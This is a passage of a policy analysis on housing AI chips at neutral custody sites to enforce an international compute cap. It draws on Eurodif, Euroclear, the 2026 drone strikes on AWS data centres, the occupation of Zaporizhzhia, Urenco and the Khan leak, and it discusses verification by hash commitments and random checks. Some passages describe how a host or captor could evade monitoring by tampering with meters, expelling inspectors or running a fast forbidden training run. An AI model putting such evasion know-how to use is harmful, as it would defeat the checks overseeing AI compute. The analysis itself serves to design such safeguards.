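| Trigger | Iran's revolution and cancelled purchases; later, sanctions | Russia's attacks on Ukraine | Russia's invasion of Ukraine |
| Recovered | $330 million in 1986, $1.6 billion in all by the end of 1991; no uranium | Nothing on public record | None of the frozen reserves by late 2026 |

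The owners lost access to their property, although France and the EU left their legal title intact, and Russia seems to have done the same. Title eventually helped Iran get its money back, but it did not get the enriched uranium delivered.

The same delay would be much worse for chips than for a loan. Iran waited 12 years from the attachment to the settlement, but it then received interest. Chips lose most of their value within about six years, so they would be nearly worthless if returned after 12. Withholding them for long enough would therefore hurt their owner about as much as confiscation, unless the agreement guarantees compensation.

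Most of the disputes were also about something other than the property. France and Iran fell out over Iran's revolution and cancelled contracts, and Russia lost access to its reserves because it had invaded Ukraine. Even if a treaty on AI chips is working well, the host could join a war or impose sanctions for unrelated reasons. The treaty should therefore forbid the host to hold chips as security for debts or to include them in sanctions without the international body's consent.

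### Withholding and using

The reserves at Euroclear also show that a host can withhold property without making full use of it. The EU has blocked Russia's access to the reserves and, since 2024, has sent Ukraine the windfall profits that Euroclear earns on them, but it has left the reserves themselves in place. For a compute cap, the difference between withholding and using matters more than ownership. If a host switches off the chips and refuses to return them, the owner suffers a loss, but nobody gets a forbidden model. Starting a large training run on them would be a breakout, which threatens every party to the agreement.

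If an owner seems to be preparing a breakout, the host is supposed to keep that owner's chips locked up, and the other parties will want it to. The problem in the Eurodif and Euroclear cases is that institutions on the holder's side decided whether withholding was justified. French courts ruled on a debt that the French state had guaranteed, and the EU wrote the regulation that the Russian central bank is now challenging. An owner would have more reason to accept such a decision from an international body in which it had a say.

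A host that withholds a partner's share can also end up using it. Iran's loan helped to pay for the Tricastin plant, which went on enriching uranium for other customers after Iran dropped out. If the host of a chip site cut a partner off, the partner's share would likewise remain in the building, and the host could be tempted to use it. Even a tenth of a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could exceed 10^24 FLOP in about three days. The agreement should therefore require a partner's share to be switched off when the partner loses access, rather than passed to the others.

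Outsiders may find it difficult to tell whether a host is only withholding the chips or also using them. An owner that used its chips over the internet could no longer monitor them once the host cut the connection, and the host could claim that they were switched off while it used them for a training run. But a large run uses so much electricity that foreign inspectors reading the meters would quickly detect it, unless the host tampered with the meters or expelled the inspectors. A host that only wanted to withhold the chips would have good reason to let the inspectors stay, because the other parties might otherwise assume that it was using the chips and attack the site.

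### Why three cases prove only so much

These disputes are well known because something went wrong, so they don't show how often hosts break their promises. Belgium, Italy and Spain had property in the same French plant and no comparable quarrel with France, and many other arrangements of this kind have probably run for decades without attracting much attention. Iran's complaints against France, Germany and the United States also aren't three independent failures, since all of them followed the same revolution.

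These disputes are also weak evidence about breakout. France already had nuclear weapons and its own enrichment technology, so Iran's 50 tonnes of natural uranium could not have given France any new military power. Belgium could not turn Russia's reserves into a weapon either. A host with a large stock of AI chips might be far more tempted to use them, and none of these disputes tested whether a government would resist that temptation.

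Finally, the owner in each case was a single state at odds with its host or its host's allies. France could refuse Iran, and the EU could refuse Russia, without offending many friendly states. A host that refused to return chips to a body run jointly by the United States and China would antagonise both. That should make a host more reluctant to refuse, but if the two powers were close to war, it might have to choose between them.

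## Can a custody site survive armed attack or occupation?

A host government that intends to keep its promises may still lose the chips to a stronger country. Rivals can accept a small neutral state as host partly because it threatens nobody, but it may also be unable to defend a data centre. Two recent attacks illustrate the risk. In 2026 Iran wrecked American data centres in the Gulf from the air, and in 2022 Russia captured a Ukrainian nuclear power plant, which it still holds.

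### The drone strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three data centres run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing arm. According to Brookings, Iran was responding to Operation Epic Fury, the bombing campaign that the United States had begun in February. Fortune (2026) reported that drones hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates directly and that another landed near a site in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from the fire suppression systems caused more damage. Banking, payment and delivery apps failed across the region, according to a later Fortune article (2026).

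Cloud companies divide each region into separate zones so that an accident such as a fire or power cut in one leaves the others running. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the strikes disabled two of the three Emirati zones at once, so the usual backup plans failed.

Repairs went badly. At the end of April, AWS still listed 37 services in the Emirates as disrupted and expected recovery to take several months (Khaleej Times, *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*, 2026). On 15 September, it announced that it could not restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the Emirates (AFP, *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers*, 2026). By then, the whole Bahrain region was effectively offline and AWS was replacing the equipment (Haranas, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By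 Iran Strikes*, 2026). Some of this damage may be from later attacks, because Iran hit the sites several times (Tom's Hardware, *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*).

Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guards targeted the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Fortune reported that the American military runs some work on AWS, including intelligence tasks that use Anthropic's Claude. NDTV reported that Tehran regards any facility in the region that American forces use for strikes on Iran as a legitimate target.

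Bahrain hosts the US Navy's Fifth Fleet, so these strikes don't show that Iran would have attacked a neutral country. But Iran said it attacked because of what the computers were doing, and that reason could apply in any country. If a depository did military work for one rival, the other would have the same reason to bomb it. The agreement could forbid military work, but a government at war would have to believe that the ban was being obeyed, and nobody can tell from outside what a chip is computing.

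An air attack on the depository would be a problem for the treaty as well as the chips' owners if the attacker had chips elsewhere. Most of Amazon's customers recovered by restoring copies of their data in other regions, but destroyed chips can't be restored from a backup. Although those chips could no longer be used to break the compute cap, a government with 100,000 undeclared H100-equivalents at home could destroy the depository and then have far more computing power than anyone whose chips had been inside.

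### Inspectors inside an occupied plant

The six-reactor Zaporizhzhia plant in south-eastern Ukraine is Europe's largest nuclear power station. On 1 March 2022, five days into its invasion, Russia wrote to the IAEA to say that its forces controlled the territory around the plant, according to the IAEA's *Update 6* (2022). By the morning of 4 March they also controlled the plant. The IAEA's *Update 11* (2022) reported that a projectile had set fire to a training building and two people were hurt, but that the reactors' safety systems were intact and no radioactive material had escaped.

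Russia had captured a working plant with its staff. One reactor was still running at 60% power that morning, under the regular operators. UN News (2022) reported that within days the operators needed the Russian commander's approval for any management decision, including technical decisions about the reactors. The plant kept supplying electricity, with interruptions, until September. An invader may therefore capture a custody site that still works, rather than one that has been powered down and had its disks wiped. Six months of operation would be more than enough for a 29-day training run, if the invader brought its own AI engineers.

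IAEA staff have been at the plant since September 2022, monitoring its safety and reporting to the outside world. The IAEA's *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2025) records explosions, gunfire and Russian military equipment on the site. The agency has also brokered local ceasefires, nine by December 2026, so that crews could repair the power lines. These repairs made an accident less likely.

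None of this has returned the plant to Ukraine. The IAEA's member states have repeatedly called on Russia to withdraw, but it has stayed. Russia also limits what the inspectors can see. In February 2026, according to ReliefWeb, the IAEA's team asked to inspect a damaged switchyard that serves one of the plant's power lines, in an area the team had been unable to enter for several years.

In late 2026, the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant was on the front line with all six reactors in cold shutdown, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026). Reuters' *IAEA working with Russia, Ukraine on ceasefire to repair power link* (2026) reported that the plant generates no power but needs electricity to cool its fuel, and that each side routinely accuses the other of endangering it. On 25 November, the plant lost all external power for the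 28th time in the war. The ninth loss was in July 2025, so the next 19 came in less than 17 months. Staff turned off the heating to save diesel for the emergency generators. A ninth local ceasefire took effect on 5 December, and Xinhua's *9th local ceasefire takes effect at Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, repairs completed* (2026) reported that crews had finished crucial repairs.

Inspectors at a captured chip site would probably achieve less than the IAEA has at the nuclear plant Russia occupies in Ukraine. Russia has a reason to tolerate the IAEA, since a nuclear accident could harm Russians too. A government training a forbidden model would want the inspectors gone at once, though expelling them would at least alert everyone else.

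A captured chip site's need for electricity would help the other parties. Inspectors at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant try to keep the power on, but here everyone except the captor would want it off. A hall of 100,000 H100s needs at least 70 megawatts, which is hard to supply near a front line. If the agreement allowed only a few hours' worth of diesel on site, cutting the grid connection would stop a month-long run, though it might come too late to stop one that needed only 7 hours.

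Written promises did little to protect Ukraine. In 1994 Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders when it agreed to give up the nuclear weapons left on its soil. Kazakhstan, which now hosts the uranium bank, received the same promise on the same day.

### What the law of neutrality asks

A convention agreed at The Hague in 1907 sets the basic rules for neutral states in a land war. The states at war must not violate neutral territory or move troops, munitions or supplies across it. The neutral state must prevent them from doing so, and any restrictions it places on trade or communications must apply equally to both sides. It may resist violations by force without becoming a party to the war.

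Idle storage fits these rules fairly well. If the owners went to war with each other, the host would keep both sides' crates sealed until the war ended. Giving one side its chips back could look like military support, which is another reason not to give the host the power to release them.

Remote use of the chips is harder to reconcile with the law of neutrality. The 1907 convention lets a neutral state leave its telegraph and telephone lines open to belligerents if it treats them alike, and a cloud service that anyone can rent is rather like a telephone line. But the convention also forbids a belligerent from setting up a radio station on neutral soil to communicate with its forces, or from using one that it built there before the war for purely military purposes and never opened to the public. A hall of American chips running software for the American military would be more like the radio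 station.

The Tallinn Manual, a study by international lawyers of how existing law applies to cyber operations, similarly concludes that a neutral state may not knowingly let belligerents conduct hostile operations from computers on its territory. If the state fails to stop them, the injured side may itself act against those computers. A host that ignored military work at the depository could therefore lose some of the legal protection that made it attractive as a host.

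The agreement should ban military work in peacetime as well, and require the host to switch off both rivals' chips if they go to war with each other. The shutdown rule would apply equally to both rivals, but it would hurt one more if that side had sent 70% of its chips abroad and the other only 20%. This is another reason for the rivals to deposit their chips in matched batches.

The law limits what a belligerent may do, but it can't keep an army out. Prussia and other powers guaranteed Belgium's neutrality in 1839, but Germany invaded in August 1914 because its plan for defeating France ran through Belgium. It occupied most of the country for four years. The guarantee did help bring Britain into the war. A country hosting the chips would also want guarantors, but either of the two strongest candidates, the United States and China, could itself invade.

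### The strategic balance of 1946

American officials considered this problem in March 1946, when the State Department published the Acheson-Lilienthal report, a plan for the international control of atomic energy. The report expressed doubt that inspectors could police national nuclear programmes, so it proposed an international authority that would control uranium mines and own and run every plant able to make bomb material.

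The authority's plants would still have to be in some country, and that country could seize them. The report proposed spreading the plants and stockpiles among nations to keep a "strategic balance". If one country seized those on its soil, other countries would have similar plants on theirs and would not be at a disadvantage. The report suggested writing the distribution into the authority's charter. It did not require the hosts to be neutral or weak, because the protection came from no country having much more than the others.

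Nobody has tried the idea. In June 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations that added punishments no country could veto. The Soviet Union rejected it and wanted the United States to give up its bombs first.

For AI chips, the same idea would mean dividing the stock among several hosts. Suppose the treaty covers one million H100-equivalents running at 40% utilisation. The time-to-threshold formula shows what a government would gain by seizing one site:

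| Number of hosts | Chips at each site | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days |
| 5 | 200,000 | 3.5 hours | 15 days |
| 10 | 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |

If a dangerous model needs 10^26 FLOP, spreading the chips across ten hosts instead of one would give the other parties four weeks, rather than three days, to negotiate, cut the power or send troops. At 10^24 FLOP, ten hosts would still leave them only 7 hours. To give them three days at that threshold, the treaty would need about 103 sites under separate control, and it is hard to imagine that many suitable host governments.

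The balance also works differently for AI than for bombs. If one of ten hosts broke the cap, the other nine could link their sites and reach 10^26 FLOP in a little over three days. They could start almost 26 days late and still finish first, so a host hoping for a lead would have little reason to try. But they would have to break the cap themselves. With bombs, a second armed country may deter the first from attacking, but if the danger with AI is that nobody can control the model, training a second one makes things worse.

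### When several sites fall together

Dividing the chips among several sites helps only if the sites stay separate. With ten hosts and a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, two captured sites linked together would take 15 days to reach the threshold, five would take 6, and all ten would take 3, the same as if one host had held all the chips. If the other parties needed a week to respond, an invader or conspiracy would have to capture five sites to reach the threshold first. One that also had 100,000 undeclared chips at home would need only four.

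Amazon's data-centre zones in the Emirates were separate enough that an ordinary fire would not disable them all, but Iran could reach several of them on the same day. Russia captured two Ukrainian nuclear sites, Chernobyl and Zaporizhzhia, within nine days of invading. Hosts would therefore have to be far apart and beyond the reach of any one army. They also should not all depend on the same country for defence, because ten hosts that relied on the United States might behave much like a single host in a crisis.

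Adding hosts also raises the chance of losing at least one site. Suppose each host has a 1% chance per year of seizing its site or losing it to an invader, and that these risks are independent. With one host, the chance of at least one seizure in a decade is about 10%. With ten, it is about 63%. Each seizure would capture only a tenth of the chips, so ten hosts are still better if the others can reliably deal with a small seizure. If they can't, even a small seizure would be a disaster, and having ten hosts makes one much more likely.

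Ten hosts would also cost more than one because each site would need its own guards, inspectors and power supply. Every owner would have to trust ten governments. Five hosts on different continents may be better than ten if the extra five are unstable or close to one of the rivals.

### Leaving the sites open to a strike

If a site falls despite all this, the other parties may have to destroy it. Supporters of the coal-and-steel model of joint control would put the data centres far from cities so that a missile strike would kill few people. They regard strikes as a last resort after off-switches have failed. Any member with the weapons could strike without a vote, which would also protect members if the international body fell under hostile control.

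Iran's attacks suggest that such a strike could work. While under heavy bombardment itself, Iran disabled data centres belonging to one of the world's richest companies, and some were still beyond repair six months later. That is much longer than any training time in the table. But one of the three Emirati zones survived the first strikes, and a similar partial success might leave a captor with enough chips to continue. A captor could also truck the chips away before the strike. The other parties would have to strike early, possibly before trying everything else.

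A chip site is also easier to bomb than an occupied nuclear plant. Neither side can safely destroy the Zaporizhzhia plant, because radiation could spread over both countries, and this gives the occupier some protection. The captor of a data centre would not have that protection, but could keep foreign staff inside as hostages.

If Chinese or American troops seized a site in a third country, the other power could destroy it without attacking its rival's homeland. This would be less dangerous than bombing Texas or Inner Mongolia, but it would still kill soldiers of a nuclear-armed state.

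However, a site that is vulnerable to a justified strike is also vulnerable to unjustified ones. Its location is public, and nobody lives nearby whose death might make an attacker hesitate. The attacker could be a country at war with one of the owners, an armed group with cheap drones, or a government with hidden chips that wants to destroy everyone else's. The attacker could also falsely claim that the site had been seized to justify the strike.

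Defences against such attackers would also hinder a legitimate strike. After Iran's attacks, the Emirates began considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. A bunker that protected the chips from drones would also protect anyone who seized the site from a strike by the other parties. Hardening is also expensive and may not stop a sustained swarm of cheap drones, according to Brookings.

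A compromise would be to defend the site against drones and raiding parties but not against the heavier missiles of a major power. Armed groups and most small countries could then do little damage, while the United States and China could each still destroy a site the other had seized. Smaller members would lose the option of destroying a seized site themselves and would have to rely on the great powers to do it.

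The host would also have to consent to any strike in advance. Without that consent, a strike would be an attack on a neutral country, however good the reason. The host state agreement would need to specify who may strike, what warning and evidence are required, and who would compensate the host. A government that signed it would be authorizing foreign strikes on its own territory if it lost control of the site. It would probably demand a lot in return, and its voters might reject the agreement whatever was offered.

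## Does joint operation spread the technology? The record of Urenco

Even if no one seizes a joint facility, its staff can carry knowledge out of it. Partners who learn enough to work without the facility may slowly become the rivals its founders wanted to avoid. The longest-running test is Urenco, the uranium enrichment company that Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands founded in 1970. None of the three has left to enrich uranium alone, but in the 1970s an employee of a Dutch contractor took centrifuge designs to Pakistan.

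### How three governments shared the centrifuge

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift towards the wall and the lighter uranium-235 collects nearer the middle. All three countries had already made progress with the method when they signed a treaty in the Dutch town of Almelo on 4 March 1970 to develop and use it together. The UK government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971) contains the treaty's text.

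The Treaty of Almelo entitles Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, or a company each of them names, to equal shares in Urenco. The Dutch company, Ultra Centrifuge Nederland (UCN), held one-third in 2013, according to the Carnegie Endowment. A Joint Committee, with one representative from each government, supervises the business and decides unanimously. It approves the sites of major plants, changes in ownership, and any transfer of centrifuge information or equipment to a fourth country. It can also give Urenco binding orders on these matters. Germany therefore can't export Urenco's centrifuges, even from a German factory, if Britain or the Netherlands objects.

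Article III addresses the danger that a partner learns the technology and leaves. None of the three governments may use centrifuges commercially outside the partnership, even if it has mastered the technology. A government that wants to start new commercial research must first offer it to the joint company, which has four months to accept. The ban covers only commercial use, but a compute cap would also have to cover military and other government work.

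The partners also promised not to help any state without nuclear weapons, including Germany and the Netherlands, to get them. Urenco is not allowed to make weapons-grade uranium, and European and IAEA inspectors check its plants.

Each country agreed to build its own pilot plant, but Germany put its plant in the Netherlands for political reasons, according to WISE International, a group critical of nuclear power. Britain used its existing enrichment site at Capenhurst, and the Dutch and German plants were both built at Almelo. Urenco later opened a plant in Germany, at Gronau, and another in the United States. Because the plants are in several countries, no single host could cut off all of Urenco's production.

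### Half a century without a breakaway

Since July 1981, any partner has been free to leave with a year's notice. The Dutch treaty register, Verdragenbank, lists no withdrawals in its entry *collaboration in the development and exploitation of the gas centrifuge process*. A country that left would still have to follow the rules on secrecy, weapons and inspection until the partners agreed on replacements.

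The treaty also protects supply. Urenco must do its best to meet every order from customers in the three countries, even if it has to build new capacity. If it can't finance an order, it must still fill it when the customer's country agrees to provide the missing money. *URENCO 1970‒2020* (2020), by Laka, a Dutch archive critical of nuclear power, described the company as a major player on the world market, but with too much capacity and a shrinking order book. No founding partner seems to have had a dispute like Iran's with Eurodif.

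Financial interests have put some strain on the arrangement. In 2012 the Dutch government wanted to keep its share for security and non-proliferation reasons, but in May 2013 it announced a plan to sell. The Carnegie Endowment reported that Dutch officials expected a higher price if all the shareholders sold together, because the buyer would then control Urenco. Any sale would have had to comply with the treaty. According to Urenco's *Annual Report 2022*, changes in ownership were still a matter for the Joint Committee. A joint AI facility would need a similar rule, because otherwise a partner could sell its stake to a company that another partner would not have admitted.

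Urenco shows that countries able to leave a joint venture and work alone may prefer to stay. It is weaker evidence on whether a newcomer could learn enough to leave, since the founders already had centrifuge programmes. The founders were also military allies, and none of them expected a decisive advantage from enriching uranium alone, whereas the United States or China might expect one from a forbidden AI model.

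### How Khan obtained the designs

In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined FDO, an Amsterdam firm that worked on centrifuges for UCN. He never worked for Urenco directly. He stayed at FDO for about three years, including a short spell at Almelo as a translator, and returned to Pakistan in 1975. Norman Lamont, a junior energy minister, gave this account to the British Parliament in December 1979 (Hansard, 1979).

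How much Khan took was long disputed. In the Dutch government's 1980 public report, investigators said they could not establish beyond doubt that he had deliberately taken or passed on secrets (Kernenergie in Nederland, an archive on Dutch nuclear power). But Kernenergie in Nederland (2005), citing a radio investigation, later revealed that a secret report from the same inquiry had concluded that he could have gathered everything FDO knew about centrifuges. Stop Wapenhandel, a Dutch group opposed to the arms trade, lists four centrifuge models whose technology reached Pakistan, including the 4-M, which was still under development when Khan had access to it.

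Khan also learned which companies sold the parts. Tam Dalyell, the member of Parliament who had called the debate, thought this might be the most important thing Khan took, because Pakistan had too little industry to make many of the parts itself. Khan became central to Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme, and in 2004 he admitted selling enrichment technology to other countries (Breivik and Toft, 2007, *The A.Q. Khan network*). Pakistani-type centrifuges reached Iran and Libya.

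The Netherlands reported the breach to the Joint Committee long after it happened. Dalyell put the delay at four years. He argued that an earlier warning might have led Britain to ask why Pakistan wanted British inverters, electrical devices that can control the speed of centrifuge motors. Britain began to restrict exports of suitable inverters only in November 1978. In 1981 Dutch prosecutors announced a criminal investigation of Khan, but they issued no arrest warrant because they could not have him extradited.

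### Was joint ownership to blame?

Weak security in the Netherlands was the main cause. Joint ownership should have made Khan's access harder. Under the partners' rules, a citizen of a fourth country could see confidential centrifuge information only if the Joint Committee expressly agreed. Britain and Germany could each have refused him, but the Dutch authorities never asked them. FDO was a contractor to the Dutch partner, and the Netherlands might well have employed a firm like it in a purely national programme. *Part 1* (2021), a history of the affair, notes that the United States had already pressed the Netherlands and others in the 1960s to classify centrifuge technology, partly because it feared that a foreigner might get the designs.

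But the partnership did put more technology within reach of a thief in the Netherlands. One of the four models, the G-2, was a German design, and the Dutch had it because the partners were pooling their work. The project also needed translators because the partners worked in three languages, and Khan went to Almelo to translate.

The partnership's own weakness was in enforcement. The three governments wrote the security rules together, but each enforced them on its own territory, and the others had to trust that it did so properly. Britain and Germany therefore had no good way to notice a Dutch mistake, though they shared its consequences. In September 1979 the Joint Committee found the rules adequate in principle. It strengthened the monitoring and asked each country's security authorities for regular reports, but each country remained responsible for enforcement on its own territory.

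A joint AI facility should go further and have its own security staff, with the right to check contractors in every partner country. These checks would have to cover the people who replace broken chips and maintain the cooling, as well as the senior engineers. The partners should also have to report a suspected leak to each other within hours, because anyone with enough chips could start using a stolen AI model the same day, whereas Khan needed years to turn what he had learned into a working plant.

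### Closed boxes and the American plant

Later partners had much less access to Urenco's technology than the founders did, because they worked under black-box arrangements, as at Eurodif. Under such an arrangement, a partner can even run a plant without learning how its machines work. In 2005 Urenco and the French company Areva were setting up a separate company to develop and make centrifuges, according to the Tractatenblad (2005), the Dutch treaty series. Separating manufacture from operation makes a black box easier to maintain, because the people who run a plant don't need to know how to build its centrifuges.

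For the plant in the United States, near Eunice in New Mexico, the three founding governments first needed an agreement with Washington. They signed it in July 1992, and Tractatenblad's *vestiging, bouw en exploitatie van een installatie voor de verrijking van uranium* (1992) prints the text. It places these limits on the host:

| Subject | Rule for the United States |
|---|---|
| Use | Only peaceful, non-explosive use of the technology, the plant and its uranium |
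| Passing the technology on | Only to the other parties to the agreement |
| Access to secrets | Only for people whom the American regulator or one of the three founders' security agencies has authorised |
| Lowering the level of secrecy | Only with the founders' consent |
| Loss or suspected leak | The regulator must tell the founders without delay |
| Using the information for other purposes | Only with written consent from all three founders |

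The American regulator has to understand the plant well enough to license it, so the box is not completely closed. But the United States accepted foreign restrictions on a plant on its own soil, despite having nuclear weapons and long experience of enrichment. The agreement runs for 30 years and then renews for 15 unless one side objects. Most of the restrictions last as long as the technology remains under American control, even if the agreement expires.

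An annex controls information going the other way, from the plant back to Urenco. American law treats some of the plant's operating data as secret, even though the centrifuges are Urenco's. Urenco therefore writes a guide to the data it expects, based on its European plants. It may receive only data whose technical content it already knows, and American officials regularly check what it has received. The owner of chips in a foreign depository would need a similar arrangement. It would want fault reports on its own machines, and the host and other partners would want to be sure the reports contained nothing else.

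A black box keeps partners from learning how a machine works, but it can also keep inspectors from enforcing a compute cap. If they can't look inside at all to see what the machine is doing, they can't tell a permitted job from a forbidden one.

### What could leak from a shared AI site

The most dangerous thing to lose would be a model's weights, or parameters. Training methods are harder to steal all at once, but engineers learn them through their work and can't be made to forget them. Users' workloads may include medical records or government documents. The chips also contain design secrets.

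A custody site would hold only some of these, depending on what its chips were doing.

| Secret | Idle chips | Remote use with finished models | Joint training laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | None, if the owner has wiped the equipment | Yes | Yes |
| Training methods | None | Few | Yes |
| Users' workloads | None | Yes | Depends on the work |
| Chip designs | Yes, in the hardware | Yes, in the hardware | Yes, in the hardware |

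The chip designs are the least worrying. An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers. One way to map them is to photograph a layer under a microscope, strip it off and repeat. This destroys the chip and might not work, according to *Verification for International AI Governance*. Inspectors would notice a missing chip when they next counted the stock, and a spy could get the same model more easily elsewhere. Staff at a warehouse of wiped chips would therefore learn little from them.

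Remote use is riskier. Some recent Nvidia chips offer confidential computing, which keeps a program and its data hidden even from the people who run the machine. But Nvidia did not design the version on its Hopper chips, which include the H100, to resist sophisticated physical attacks, and the people running a depository would have the physical access to attempt one. Even an electricity meter can leak data if it measures a chip's power use a thousand times a second. Inspectors watching for large training runs should receive only average power readings, which are much safer and still show roughly how much computing is going on.

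### A data centre that neither side can read

*Verification for International AI Governance* proposes a way for two rival countries to check each other's computations without seeing them. Simple hardware in each country's data centres would record what the chips do, and those records would be tested in a neutral data centre that both countries had inspected and continued to monitor.

The records depend on a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters that fixes a piece of data without revealing it. In a simple version, the hardware takes the data d and a random number r and calculates

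c = H(d, r)

where H is a hash function, a calculation that is easy to do and practically impossible to reverse. The other side receives only c. If the owner later changed even one character of d, the result would no longer match.

Suppose American inspectors want to check a job that a Chinese data centre ran. They already have the commitment, c. China sends the full, encrypted record of the job to the neutral data centre, and the United States sends its tests, which it also wants to keep secret. The computers there recalculate c to confirm that China has supplied the true record, and then run the tests or repeat part of the job. Both governments learn whether the job passed, and the computers delete everything else.

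They would not need to check every job. A forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP would take up about 0.08% of a year's work at a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents. If inspectors divide the year's work into equal small pieces and choose n of them at random, the chance that they miss the run entirely is

(1 − 0.0008)^n

This falls to about 5% when n is 3,750, or roughly ten checks a day. The calculation assumes that the commitments cover all the work at the site and that the tests can identify a piece of a forbidden run. A check may come after the run has finished, so random checks are better at deterring secret cheating than at stopping an open seizure.

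Scher and Thiergart describe a similar method, in which a data centre accounts for how its chips were used and shows that too little chip time is left unexplained for a forbidden run. They too would repeat some of the declared work in a data centre that all parties trusted, but they call such infrastructure "a tall order".

### Who would build it, and why either side would trust it

Neither government would trust a building the other had supplied, so both would have to help construct, guard and maintain it. American and Soviet specialists developed nuclear verification equipment together during the Cold War. The two governments could also publish the designs and pay outsiders to find flaws in them.

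The chips are the hardest part to trust. Nobody knows how to examine an advanced chip completely without destroying it, or how to prove that two chips are identical. An inspector could take apart 50 chips, find nothing wrong, and still not know whether the 51st had a hidden back door.

There are ways around this for the recording hardware. It can use older and simpler chips that inspectors can examine, or the two sides can manufacture the chips together. Each side could also put its own device on the same network cable. Both devices should produce the same commitments, and a mismatch would raise an alarm. Optical splitters could help, since they copy the light in a fibre-optic cable without any electronics.

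The neutral data centre has a harder problem, because it needs fast AI chips to rerun AI jobs, and those are the chips that nobody can inspect. An American company designs the leading ones and a Taiwanese company makes them, so China would have good reason to worry about back doors. Cutting the building off from all outside networks would make it much harder for a compromised chip to leak secrets, but the monitoring equipment also has to send its reports out.

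Other protections would not depend on trusting the chips. Both governments would read the checking programs before they ran. Nothing would enter or leave the building without the consent of both, and each might keep the right to wipe the computers if the building came under attack. The owner's site could also lock a new model with two keys, one from each side, so that the owner could not use it until it had passed the checks.

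Computers would do most of the checking because people can't be made to forget what they have seen. *Verification for International AI Governance* would allow human assessors to examine a disputed case and report only a yes or no. Afterwards they might have to avoid jobs in AI companies and government for some years, or in an extreme case live for years in an isolated place. Few people would accept such terms, but Khan's career shows why a government might ask for them.

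### Where it could stand, and what nobody has built

The proposed site is a country not strongly aligned with either rival. If the checking centre were in the United States, China would fear for the secrets it sent there, and the United States would have the same fear about a centre in China. The host would gain little power, since the centre would do only checking work and delete its data afterwards. The rivals could also use several such centres in different countries, so that no host could halt the inspections by closing one.

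*Verification for International AI Governance* briefly considers putting much more computing in neutral data centres, including AI development and everyday use. The checks could then take place in the same building, so the data would never have to leave. This is close to neutral custody, with both rivals moving their chips in matching steps, but the paper doesn't work out the terms with the host. A small checking centre would be a sensible trial, because a host could show it was reliable with a few machines before anyone trusted it with a large stock.

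As of December 2026, nobody seems to have built a mutually verified data centre. Confidential computing, hash functions and tamper-evident seals already exist. The missing technology includes network hardware that both rivals trust and that is fast enough for a large AI site, and tests good enough for governments to base a treaty on. Security is the largest gap. In July 2025, no publicly known method could reliably protect such a centre against the most capable states, and opening it to a rival's inspectors makes that harder.

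Construction could still begin before a treaty exists. The recording hardware might take only months of concentrated work, but new security features inside the chips would take several years to design and put into wide use. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar delay with the equipment that checked missiles leaving a Soviet factory under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range weapons. Work on that equipment had begun years before they signed.

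## Can remote locks do the work of a safe location?

If AI chips stopped working as soon as someone seized them, their location would matter much less. Owners could keep them in their own country or rent space in any country with cheap power. In 2006, two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) proposed this kind of protection against seizure for a uranium enrichment plant in Iran.

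### Centrifuges built to break

*Iran as a Pioneer Case for Multilateral Nuclear Arrangements* (Thomson and Forden, 2006) suggested that Iran and Western governments jointly own and run a uranium enrichment plant in Iran. Iran would promise not to enrich uranium anywhere else, and Western technicians would be in the plant day and night.

The partners would start with Iran's own inefficient centrifuges and replace them with machines leased from Urenco, eventually about 50,000 of them, according to Thomson and Forden in The Forward's *Multilateral Enrichment in Iran Is An Investment in Nonproliferation*. Only Urenco nationals would handle the sensitive parts. The machines would also have self-destruct mechanisms, to deter Iran from taking over the plant and to deny it working machines if it did.

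Lewis (2006), in *Forden and Thomson in JIR*, a post on the blog Arms Control Wonk, quotes Forden and Thomson's explanation of how centrifuges might be designed to break if Iran tried to repurpose them. Operators normally keep centrifuge rotors spinning permanently, but Iran would have to stop them to rearrange the plant for weapons-grade uranium. Designers might be able to make the bearing under each rotor, which is very difficult to manufacture, fail when the rotor stopped. Alternatively, the rotor could smash into its casing. Forden and Thomson expected that Iran would then need many years of development before it could use the machines.

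This lock needs no signal from abroad, so Iran could not defeat it by cutting a cable, and the partners would not have to agree to use it. But a long power failure might also stop the rotors and wreck the plant. The lock also relies on a guess about how Iran would misuse the machines. Ian Davis and Paul Ingram, of the British American Security Information Council, told the British Parliament in 2007 that Iran might make highly enriched uranium simply by feeding low-enriched uranium back through its centrifuges. If Iran could do that without stopping the rotors, the bearings would never break. Davis and Ingram still urged the government to seriously consider the plan.

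### Why the critics were not reassured

Jeffrey Lewis had already raised the main objection in Arms Control Wonk's *Centrifuges & Limited Enrichment* (2006), which was that Iran could nationalise the plant, expel the inspectors and start making bomb material. He thought this unlikely but worth taking seriously. He called the self-destruct idea "too clever by half" and asked whether any large industrial plant had ever had such a mechanism. He tentatively suggested instead removing some of the earth above Iran's underground plant at Natanz to make it easier to bomb.

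Thomson (2007), in *The Iranian nuclear crisis*, did not claim that the mechanism would solve the problem. He conceded that if Iran seized the plant, it should in principle be able to make enough material for a bomb within months. He defended the plan mainly on political grounds, since Iran would be stealing from powerful governments and announcing that it wanted a bomb well before it had one. A government set on getting a bomb would do better to refuse the plan.

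This argument is much weaker for chips. Iran would have been exposed to retaliation for months, whereas a hall with 100,000 H100-equivalents could pass 10^24 FLOP in 7 hours.

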